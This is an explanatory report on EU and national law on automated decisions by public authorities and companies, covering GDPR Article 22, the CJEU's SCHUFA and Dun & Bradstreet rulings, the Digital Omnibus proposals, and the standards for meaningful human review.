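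Under design A, for instance, the agency might tell the woman that the program would have continued her benefit if her form had stated that she could not sit for more than two hours. She could then check whether the program had misread her form. But this kind of explanation might not reveal that the two-hour limit was unlawful, or that the agency had derived it from faulty records, as Idaho did with its formula for care budgets.

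Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this approach because a member state may not decide the result of that weighing in advance.

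In the case about Houston's secret teacher scores, the Texas court let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial because they could not check their scores, but it did not require the software company to reveal its secrets. Under the CJEU's procedure, an independent body reviews the secret and could also examine other people's data where a score depends on that data. The person affected may still see only part of the explanation and have to trust that body's judgment about the rest.

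The right to an explanation also applies when a law authorizes the decision, unlike the safeguards in Article 22(3). However, national law can restrict this right where necessary and proportionate to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security. A tax office might use this restriction to withhold the exact signals its fraud detection program uses.

The judgment concerned decisions based solely on automated processing. If an official meaningfully reviews the program's output, the claimant may have to rely on other rules, such as the duty to give reasons under national administrative law or the right to an explanation in the EU AI Act.

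### Police forces and EU institutions

Two other EU laws contain versions of Article 22. Article 11 of Directive 2016/680 covers police, prosecutors and other authorities when they process personal data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 covers the EU's own institutions, for example when an EU agency decides whether to give a researcher a grant.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Directive 2016/680, Article 11 | Regulation 2018/1725, Article 24 |
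|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effects covered | Any | Adverse effects only | Any |
| Exceptions | Contract, EU or national law, explicit consent | EU or national law | Contract, EU law, explicit consent |
| Does the text expressly require an authorizing law to provide human intervention? | No | Yes | No |

The police cannot rely on a suspect's consent, and any law that lets them automate a decision must give people at least a right to human intervention. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

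### The Commission's attempt to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included a new version of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Under that wording, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" but "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The new version no longer refers to a right. The Commission said the change would provide greater legal certainty.

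Under the Commission's new wording, any automated decision outside the three exceptions would still have been unlawful, and it would have been clearer that the ban applies whether or not anyone objects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, therefore overstated the effect when it objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Dropping the word "right" could still have mattered in close cases, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might have been less strict about a list of conditions for something the law permits.

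The change to the contract exception was more substantial. It would have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Supporters could fairly argue that the current test is hard to satisfy, because a bank employee can almost always assess a loan application by hand. The Commission's explanatory text told controllers to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but it did not require them to consider whether a person could have done the job with less harm. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warned in its *Assessment of the first draft* that companies could justify automated decisions more easily under the new test.

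The Commission also appears to have made a drafting error. It moved the exceptions from the second paragraph of Article 22 to the first but did not update the paragraph on safeguards, which would still have referred to exceptions in the second. Courts would probably have worked out what the Commission meant, but the error was awkward because the amendment was meant to provide legal certainty.

The proposal would have changed little for benefit agencies. It kept the wording of the exception for decisions authorized by law, so agencies would still have needed a law with suitable safeguards.

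### Who counts as identifiable, and who may ask?

Other parts of the Omnibus could affect automated decisions indirectly. Article 22 applies only to personal data, and the Commission proposed that information should not be personal for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. Suppose a benefit agency removes claimants' names and sends their files to a contractor for automated scoring. Under the proposed definition, the contractor could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its work. The agency would have remained bound because it knew who the claimants were.

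In a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the Omnibus's new definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states also opposed the new definition.

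The Commission also wanted to let controllers refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abused the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This could have weakened the right to an explanation that the CJEU had just recognized in *Dun & Bradstreet*. A claimant who asks how a program reached its result usually wants to win back her benefit, and an agency might have argued that this was not a data protection purpose. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

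In their February draft, the member states' negotiators replaced the Commission's test with one requiring the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention". One of their examples was someone who makes a request and then offers to withdraw it in return for a benefit from the controller. A request from a claimant who wants to check a decision about herself should not count as abusive under this test. EDRi still asked for an explicit statement that people need not justify their requests and that a broad request is not abusive in itself.

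### From the February draft to late 2026

The Council's February draft, prepared by the country then chairing its meetings, deleted the new version of Article 22 and would have left the existing article in force. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged the negotiators not to reopen the subject. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise was less pleased with the Council's general direction, complaining in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states were retreating from simplifying the GDPR.

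The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, rewrote Article 22 again but restored the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision. It put the exceptions in the same paragraph as the right and corrected the reference in the paragraph on safeguards. It also brought back part of the Commission's approach to contracts, with an explanation that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could make it.

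The May draft also made a change that could matter to public authorities. Article 22 currently refers to a law that authorizes the decision, whereas the draft referred to a law that authorizes "such processing". An agency might argue that a law permitting it to process claimants' data automatically was enough, even if that law did not mention automated decisions. The draft gave this argument more support than the current wording does. The argument would still be weak, because the law would have to contain safeguards and "such processing" refers to processing that produces a decision on its own.

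The member states' final negotiating position, agreed in October, replaced these drafts. According to White, its main changes to the GDPR concern pseudonymized data, biometric verification and the use of personal data to train AI. The AI provision has been the most controversial. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by Max Schrems's Austrian privacy group, called it "digital expropriation" because companies could generally treat their commercial interest in AI as a sufficient reason to use personal data. Public authorities cannot rely on such an interest when carrying out their official tasks, although contractors that build their software might. Neither could use it to avoid Article 22, which applies in addition to the rules on when someone may process data at all.

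Rijo reported that the European Parliament still had no position in late October, although two of its committees had published a joint draft in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the joint draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed. The changes were still proposals in mid-November, so public authorities remain bound by Article 22 as the EU adopted it in 2016.

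## Which European countries let authorities decide by computer alone?

Germany, France, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands let public authorities make some decisions by computer alone. Article 22 permits this where national law authorizes the decision and protects the people affected, so the rules that apply to a claimant depend largely on her country's legislation.

The five laws differ on which decisions an authority may automate. They also differ on machine learning, in which a program derives its criteria from past data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

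| | What an authority may automate | Machine learning | Who answers for the result | How a person reaches a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (general rule) | Decisions that a legal provision opens to automation, if they involve no discretion or margin of judgment | Not mentioned | The authority | Usually an objection, otherwise a lawsuit |
| France | Individual decisions that use no sensitive data | Not as the sole basis, if the system revises its own rules unchecked | The authority, which must be able to explain the result in detail | Administrative appeal |
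| Finland | Decisions that need no case-by-case consideration, or in which an official has done that part | Excluded | The authority and designated individuals | Free request for review |
| Sweden | Any decision, unless another law prevents it | Not mentioned | The authority | Appeal, submitted through the authority |
| Netherlands | Decisions necessary for a legal duty or public task, without profiling | Excluded where it evaluates people | The authority | Objection |

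### Germany

Germany's general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, has applied since 1 January 2017. It lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment (lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether to make an owner demolish an illegal shed. It has a margin of judgment when it makes the final decision on whether the facts meet a vague standard, as when examiners grade an oral exam.

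A provision that allows automated decisions can be very short. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets Germany's public broadcasters automatically issue notices for the fee that households pay to fund them, and repeats the exclusion of decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgment. It contains no safeguards of its own, so households must rely on the general law on objections and lawsuits.

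Birner's *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* analyzes the separate rules for tax and social security alongside section 35a. These rules require no further legal provision and do not mention discretion. An authority may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can supply a reason, and so reach a human before the decision, by writing in the part of the tax return reserved for information an official should read.

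If the woman with the spinal injury lived in Leipzig, the social security rule would apply to her, and the agency would have to consider any relevant facts she reported, even if the program would not have picked them up. The general procedure act contains the same duty, and the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg took up a matching provision for the state's own authorities. If her doctor's report described pain that none of design A's medical codes covers, an official should have read it.

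She could reach an official afterward by filing an objection. In social insurance cases, an objection generally keeps payments going until the agency rules on it. But some German states have abolished the objection stage in many other fields, so the first human to look at an automated decision there may be a judge. That is hard to reconcile with *SCHUFA*, in which the CJEU indicated that an authorizing law must provide for human intervention.

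The general procedure act also lets authorities skip the hearing before some automated decisions and sometimes omit the reasons. Even then, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* normally entitles the person to an explanation.

### France

France's 1978 law prohibited administrative decisions based only on an automated profile. In 2018, parliament allowed authorities to fully automate individual administrative decisions under several conditions. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and since July 2020 a decision without this notice is void. On request, the authority must explain how the program handled the person's case, including the data it used and the weight it gave to each factor. The program may not process sensitive data, such as health information. Software alone may not decide an administrative appeal.

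Senators led by Bruno Retailleau challenged the law before it took effect. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that an authority could not know which rules a self-learning program had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law because it let authorities automate decisions only under rules and criteria they had defined in advance, and because of its conditions on notice, appeals and sensitive data. An authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

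The Council also held that the authority must keep control of the program and its changes, so that it can explain each result intelligibly and in detail. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This does not exclude all machine learning. Engineers can train a model on old files, test it and then lock it so that it does not revise its own rules while deciding cases. The authority can validate each new version. The duty to explain may be the greater obstacle, because an authority may know exactly which version it used and still be unable to explain why that version refused a particular claimant.

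A more specific statute can still require people to decide. In 2020 the French students' union UNEF challenged the secrecy of the algorithms that universities used to sort applications (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). The Conseil found that admissions could not rest exclusively on an algorithm, because the education code required a committee and then the head of the institution to assess each applicant's merits. It also required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and disclose how far they had used algorithms.

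### Finland

Finland took longer to authorize automation and regulated it in more detail. In 2018 and 2019, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee examined four bills for particular fields, including immigration, and found that none defined precisely enough which decisions a computer could make. It asked the government to consider a general law instead. Parliament passed one in 2023, and it took effect on 1 May.

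Chapter 8b of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, available in English as Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), lets an authority decide a matter automatically if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For instance, a tax official can judge whether a taxpayer's explanation justifies a deduction and enter the finding, and the program can then complete the assessment.

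The program must follow "processing rules", which a companion act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The Finnish Government's bill, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*, explains that this excludes machine learning, because a system that works with probabilities does not apply a rule that a person has written. A model that no longer learns is excluded for the same reason. The Finnish test is therefore stricter than the French one.

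The companion act, published as Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), spreads responsibility among several people:

- Someone must check that the documented rules are lawful. The authority records who approved them and when.
- The authority must appoint a person to test the process before launch, and a person to monitor its results and deal with errors. One individual may do both.
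- Before launch, the authority must publish a deployment decision that gives its legal grounds and identifies who made it.

Public employees who carry out these duties can be criminally liable for misconduct in office, even if they are not civil servants. For at least five years after each case, the authority must be able to show which rules the program applied and at which stages a person took part. Under a law like this, someone in Michigan would have had to approve MiDAS's way of averaging wages as lawful.

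A person who receives an automated decision can ask for a full review free of charge, unless the decision simply granted her request. The authority may not automate the review. The government included this right because the CJEU gives the GDPR's recitals considerable weight, as it did a year later in *SCHUFA*. But a special statute may make exceptions, and Finnish Customs has started to handle some requests for review automatically under customs legislation.

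Kela, the agency that pays most Finnish social benefits, uses the law to grant, refuse and end payments automatically. According to Kela, a program can end a benefit because of a clear fact in a register, such as the recipient's death, and can end certain benefits when a recipient does not answer a request for information. Kela's *Automaattinen lakkautusratkaisu peruspäivärahaan tai työmarkkinatukeen ja automaattinen yleistukiratkaisu siirtymäajalla* (2026) covers the automatic ending of two unemployment benefits as recipients move to a new one, starting in May 2026.

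### Sweden and the Netherlands

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows authorities to make decisions through a single official, several officials acting together, or automation. It does not exclude discretionary decisions or machine learning, but other laws may restrict automation. The municipality of Sundsvall reminds its staff in *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* that the education act reserves some decisions for a school's head teacher, and that social services cases can require an investigation that a program cannot carry out.

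Swedish agencies had automated decisions on a large scale long before 2018. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, surveyed 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions about individuals and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of them without human involvement. The auditors found that some agencies had not clearly assigned responsibility for their automated processes or documented them in a readable form. They also saw a risk that agencies had cut manual checks too far. Finland's law directly addresses the first two problems, but section 28 addresses neither.

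A person in Sweden who appeals a decision sends the appeal to the agency that made it. The agency must correct a clear and important error if it can do so quickly and simply without harming any party. The act does not expressly require a person to carry out this step, so a claimant may have to wait until the appeal reaches the court to be sure that a person will consider it.

In the Netherlands, Article 40 of the act implementing the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest, provided they are not based on profiling. A program may therefore calculate child benefit from the number and ages of a family's children, but may not refuse a claim because it predicts that the parents are dishonest. The exception seldom covers machine learning about people, because most of it involves evaluating or predicting something about them.

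Article 40 requires the controller to take suitable safeguards. For private controllers, human intervention, a chance to give one's views and a right to contest the decision are sufficient, but the article does not list these for public authorities. People who disagree with an authority's decision can instead file an objection under general administrative law, and the authority must then reconsider the decision and usually offer a hearing. The limit on profiling also does not cover scores that only select files for officials to check, like those used in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

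### Bills from 2026

Austria may soon join these countries. The Austrian Government's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to a 2026 bill describe fully automated written decisions under both the general procedure act and the act on administrative penalties. In *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, a comment on an earlier draft written for the digital rights group epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) welcomed a legal framework in principle. They understood it to cover artificial intelligence as well as simpler automation, which would make Austria's law very different from Finland's.

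A bill before the German Bundestag would let migration authorities use personal data to train and test AI systems, and would create a legal basis for particular automated procedures, such as monitoring how cases progress. Section 35a would still require a separate provision allowing fully automated decisions, and many decisions about residence involve discretion.

The Finnish Government (2026) has proposed rules on automated advice to the public, intended to apply from January 2027. They would cover what a chatbot may tell a claimant about a benefit, while the 2023 legislation would still govern decisions on claims.

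### Design A in Finland and France

Finnish law would probably forbid design A for the woman's disability benefit, because deciding whether someone with a spinal injury can work usually requires case-by-case consideration. The agency could fix the problem by having an official assess her medical condition and enter the finding. The program could then apply the remaining rules and stop the payment.

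That repair would not work in France, because the program would still process information about her health, and French law forbids solely automated administrative decisions that use such data. A French official would have to make the decision, however simple the last step was.

Finnish and French law also differ in cases that involve no health data. Suppose an agency trains a model on old files to predict which tenants have moved out, and the program stops a tenant's housing benefit because she scores highly. Finland forbids this because no person wrote the rule that produced the score. France might allow it if the model cannot change itself and the agency can explain her score in detail.

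Finland and France could both allow the program to stop her housing benefit if the only reason was that she had not returned a form. The Finnish letter would have to state that the decision was automated and where to find the decision to deploy the program. The French letter would have to disclose the use of an algorithm, or she could have the decision annulled for that reason alone. In both countries, a person would normally have to decide her challenge.

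### Why discretion?

German law shows why discretion is an appealing limit on automated decisions. When a statute gives an authority a choice, the authority must make that choice in each case, and a court will annul the decision if the authority overlooked that it had one. A program that picks the same outcome every time does not make that choice. The detainees in *Velesaca v. Decker* made a similar complaint about immigration officers in New York.

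Automation raises a different difficulty when the authority has a margin of judgment, as in grading exams. German courts defer to examiners because qualified people have seen the candidate's performance and compared it with others. If a program graded the exam, the court would have no such assessment to defer to. But where the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment, only one result is legally correct, so a court can work out that result itself and correct the program's errors.

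The German limit allows computers to decide more questions of judgment than it seems to. Careful doctors may disagree about whether the woman can work, but German courts decide that question themselves, with the help of medical experts, so the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment in the legal sense. Section 35a's exclusion therefore would not protect her, and she would have to rely on the social security rule.

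Finland's test is whether a matter needs case-by-case consideration, but the authority itself decides in advance which matters do. According to the Finnish Government, an authority can automate typical cases even under a vaguely worded law, such as the one on motor insurance, if it always decides cases with certain features in the same way. It can also treat any income above a fixed amount as meeting a statutory criterion. Choosing that amount may involve as much judgment as deciding an individual case, and affect many more people.

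A badly chosen threshold mostly wastes the agency's time or money if the program approves everyone on one side of it and sends everyone else to an official. If the program refuses everyone else instead, the threshold also harms people with unusual circumstances.

Rejecting an application over a missing document can require judgment. Kela's *Automatisk avvisning av utkomststöd på grund av utebliven inlämning av kontoutdrag* (2025) is a deployment decision for software that rejects applications for social assistance, Finland's last-resort benefit, when the applicant has not supplied the necessary bank statements. Whether the statements arrived is a plain fact, but someone may need to ask why they are missing, for example if the applicant is in a hospital.

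Kela sends cases that fall outside set limits to a person, and checks a random sample of the automated decisions by hand. Its deployment decision identifies the head of the development unit as the official who approved the process. But the processing rules are in a separate document. The decision also mentions "certain other conditions" for automatic rejection without listing them, which makes it harder for applicants to find out whether the process makes an exception for people in their position.

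The boundary also requires officials to handle decisions that hardly need them. Suppose an office may give debtors more time to pay and always grants a first request for two extra weeks. Because the law gives the office discretion, section 35a would require an official to approve every request. A program would be quicker and would treat everyone alike, and a debtor who gets what she asked for has little reason to object. Finnish law could allow the office to treat these requests as typical cases and automate them.

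German courts accept that the facts sometimes leave an authority with only one lawful choice. An authority could argue that it then has no discretion, so a program may decide the case. Someone must still establish that the facts allow only one choice, which may be the hardest part of the decision.

An authority that writes its choice into a rule beforehand still exercises discretion, but others can examine how it did so. The public could comment on the American disability grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* before it took effect. The Finnish legislation requires an identified person to check that the processing rules are lawful, but does not require the authority to consult the public about them. An error in a threshold may therefore go unnoticed until someone it affects asks for a review.

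## When is human review meaningful enough to count?

An authority needs one of these national laws only if its decisions are solely automated. This gives agencies a reason to put an official at the end of an automated process and call the result a human decision. Article 22 does not specify how much that official must do, so courts and regulators have had to decide.

### The SCHUFA score

The leading case, usually called *SCHUFA*, is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a German consumer, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan from the known behavior of people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent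 (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors behind the score and their weights, which it treated as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court found that banks almost always refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores. It asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA had therefore made an automated decision merely by producing the score.

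The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, and that the score affected people significantly because of how banks used it.

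The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain its refusal but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The CJEU treated the decision as made when OQ was scored, and did not ask what the bank's staff had done with the application. No human was involved in the scoring, so a later signature at the bank could not make the process human.

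### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU gave no figure. The phrase "almost all cases" comes from the Wiesbaden court's findings of fact, and the CJEU did not say that a lower share would be insufficient. The judgment also describes the score as playing "a determining role". The German text, which is the authentic one, uses *maßgeblich*, a word closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with low scores is clearly covered. If it refuses 60, the score may be the most important factor without being decisive, and lawyers could argue either side.

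The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned only low scores, and it did not find that a good score guaranteed a loan. A program may therefore count as making automated decisions about the people it scores badly, even if officials decide freely about everyone else. For example, a benefit agency might suspend nearly every claimant whom its software rates as a high fraud risk but review the other files carefully.

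Hamburg's data protection authority said that the ruling applied more generally to decisions based on AI. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers who advise companies on data protection, consider such claims overstated. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually tell lenders to consider factors besides the score. They therefore think that the judgment rests on a questionable premise, and that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give other factors significant weight.

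Their reading of the rule is sound, but the Wiesbaden court made a finding about what lenders did, and a contract shows only what they promised to do. The CJEU accepted that finding because national courts establish the facts in preliminary references, so a company with better evidence about its customers' behavior could still win a different case.

It is also unclear whether a court should look at how people usually treat a score or at what one official did with one file. The CJEU relied on the banks' general practice. One practical reason to do so is that the GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions before anyone has used the score. Genicot points out that a credit agency can't know at that stage whether a particular bank will treat the score as its only criterion or as one of several. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, and compares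 this with a US law that requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how lenders use them.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) also took a general approach to a related question in its 2024 advice to the minister responsible for taxes, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. It treated a decision as having a "similarly significant" effect if that kind of decision could seriously affect people, whether or not it had done so in the case at hand. The CJEU dealt with the banks' reliance on the score as part of the question of effect, so reliance could arguably be judged in the same general way.

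Judging human review by an office's general practice is harder to defend when it works against the person concerned. Suppose an office usually studies its files carefully, but a computer log shows that one afternoon an official accepted 200 recommendations without opening any of the files. Nobody considered those claimants' cases, and it would be strange to deny them the protection of Article 22 because the office had treated other people better.

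Public authorities have a further argument for limiting *SCHUFA*. The CJEU was concerned about a three-party situation in which one body scored and another decided. Under design B, a benefit agency may score the file itself before one of its officials reads it and decides. The claimant can ask the agency to explain both steps, so the gap in protection is smaller. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that the ruling might not extend to situations without such a gap.

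The Dutch government reads it more broadly. In *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the state secretary applied *SCHUFA* to the tools that public bodies use to select people for checks. He concluded that a human decision is not enough if it depends mainly on an earlier automated assessment. The official's involvement must be meaningful, so she must know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision. This seems the better view, because an agency that both runs the program and approves its results has the most control, and Article 22 should not protect people least in that case.

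### What regulators expect of a reviewer

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which are still the starting point, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs authority and competence, and must consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the program's output without real influence on the result, the decision remains solely automated.

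The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned these phrases into practical questions in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft it published for consultation in March 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it issued the final guidance on 23 July and again expected reviewers to look beyond the data the algorithm used.

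That expectation matters because a reviewer who sees only the program's inputs can seldom tell that they are incomplete. In the draft's examples, an algorithm treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draws a false conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. An official could recognize both mistakes if she could open the original documents or telephone the person. Under design C, an official who sees only a medical code and a recommendation can't discover that the doctor's report describes pain that the program has no code for.

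Asking for more documents can burden the claimant, and an official should not collect sensitive data merely to show that her review was thorough. She also needs to know what the data mean. She can learn little from a risk score of 0.5, for example, unless she knows what it measures and how it compares with other people's scores.

Reviewers need authority in practice as well as on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category. However, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely overruled the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports in *Human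 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

The EDPS paper adopts four conditions from earlier academic work. The reviewer must have a practical means of overriding the system, access to the information needed to evaluate its output, and the freedom to depart from that output. The reviewer must also have "fitting intentions", meaning an aim of preventing harm to the people affected. Meeting this last condition depends largely on management. In Australia's Robodebt program, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices but were rewarded under performance targets for the number they issued, and many processed the notices without proper review.

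Neither regulator sets a minimum time for review. The Dutch regulator considers that the right amount depends on the decision, and asks whether staff must complete a certain number of cases a day. It also asks whether the reviewer could have made the decision without the algorithm. An official who could not would struggle to notice when the program is wrong. If no single reviewer understands both the medicine and the statistics in a case, the agency can have a doctor and a data specialist review it together.

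The order in which an official sees information also matters. People tend to stick to the first figure they see and follow a machine's suggestion, so the Dutch regulator recommends that officials sometimes decide before seeing the algorithm's result. It also warns against displaying risk scores in red, since the color suggests guilt before anyone has read the file.

In May 2026, the EDPS published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is for the EU's own institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to other organizations too. It calls for at least two people to independently review high-stakes decisions, such as the withdrawal of funds. It also recommends a maximum workload for each shift, override buttons that are easy to reach, a record of every override, and regular tests of how officials decide without the software. A reviewer who suspects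 a general fault should be able to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal.

On a strict reading, design C could not satisfy the checklist with a single official, however careful she was. But the EDPS did not write the checklist as a test of legal compliance, and it said its 2025 paper offered no legal interpretation. The paper recommends that agencies treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. A court could find that advice persuasive, but Article 22 contains no such presumption.

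### Must the official understand the program?

The Dutch regulator's 2024 advice described how the tax administration's software applies selection rules to every income tax return. One rule might pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. An official may check a return by hand if it triggers a rule; otherwise, the software issues the tax assessment on its own.

In the regulator's view, the official's check is meaningful if she finds out whether the rule's assumption about homeowners holds for this taxpayer. Article 22 then normally does not apply to the assessment that follows. But the regulator made an exception for cases where the official does not know precisely how the selection rule works. If a computer alone decides whom to visit at home, and the official does not know why it chose that address, the visit itself results from a solely automated decision.

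This is more demanding than the regulator's draft guidance of the following year, which asked for at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The difference hardly matters for a rule about homeowners, because an official can quickly learn the whole rule. But a machine-learning model may use hundreds of factors, and no official could say precisely how it works. The looser standard seems sufficient if the official examines the case afresh and decides on grounds she can explain. The stricter one makes more sense if she treats the model's flag as a reason to act, since she can't judge how much weight it deserves without knowing what it was based on.

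The tax administration (Belastingdienst) had trouble showing that it met either standard. In April 2025 it told the regulator that it used more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, it had based the criteria on general experience or had not documented the basis. In a letter of 8 August, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the regulator noted that for some tools there was no human intervention, or the tax administration did not know whether there was any. It asked for a plan to check all of them by 1 December 2025. In the Belastingdienst's summary, the concern was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the agency could not yet prove that it did.

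The regulator acknowledged that human intervention is not always necessary, because some selections have no significant effect on anyone. Where it is necessary, an agency that kept no record of its officials' reviews will struggle to rely on them, because the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it processes data lawfully.

### Uber's risk team in Krakow

Lack of evidence also decided the best-known court case on token review. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts because its software had detected signs of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how the software had done so, but they had a right to an explanation of its logic only if the decisions were solely automated.

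Uber replied that members of its risk team in Krakow had manually investigated each case after the software flagged it. The lower court had accepted this defense, but the appeal court rejected it, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, the judges held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". They also had no examples or figures showing how cases developed after Uber first warned a driver and temporarily blocked the account.

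Uber lost because it could not prove what the Krakow team had done. The court did not hold that the team had ignored the files, or that review in another country is worthless. The American court in *Albathani v. INS* took nearly the opposite approach, presuming that an official had reviewed every case despite his rapid pace. A European claimant who suspects rubber-stamping can make the agency produce evidence of its review, while an American claimant usually has to find evidence that the review was inadequate.

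The Amsterdam judges also considered the drivers separately. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests, but a fourth driver had not sufficiently shown that Uber had done the same to them. The result may therefore depend on what happened in each case, even when the same team at a company handles them all.

The Ola case was more about the effects of automated decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola records that drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way the company allocated rides. In its 2024 advice, the Dutch regulator concluded from the Uber and Ola rulings that automated decisions can be significant because they reduce a driver's work and income, because they involve accusations that could cost him his taxi license, or because many small decisions add up. A benefit agency's program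 could have a similar effect if it repeatedly delayed the same woman's payments, even without formally refusing her anything.

The judgments required the companies to give information but did not decide whether the drivers should get their accounts back. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for its delay in complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

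### Austria's jobseekers

A court may also have to judge human review before a system is fully in use, when there are few past decisions to examine. The Austrian employment service, AMS, planned to score jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups, which would influence the help they received. Its advisers would make the final decision. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban later that year.

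On 21 December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back because the lower court had not adequately established how far the scores would determine what advisers did. The advisers' formal power to disagree with the scores was therefore not enough to decide the case.

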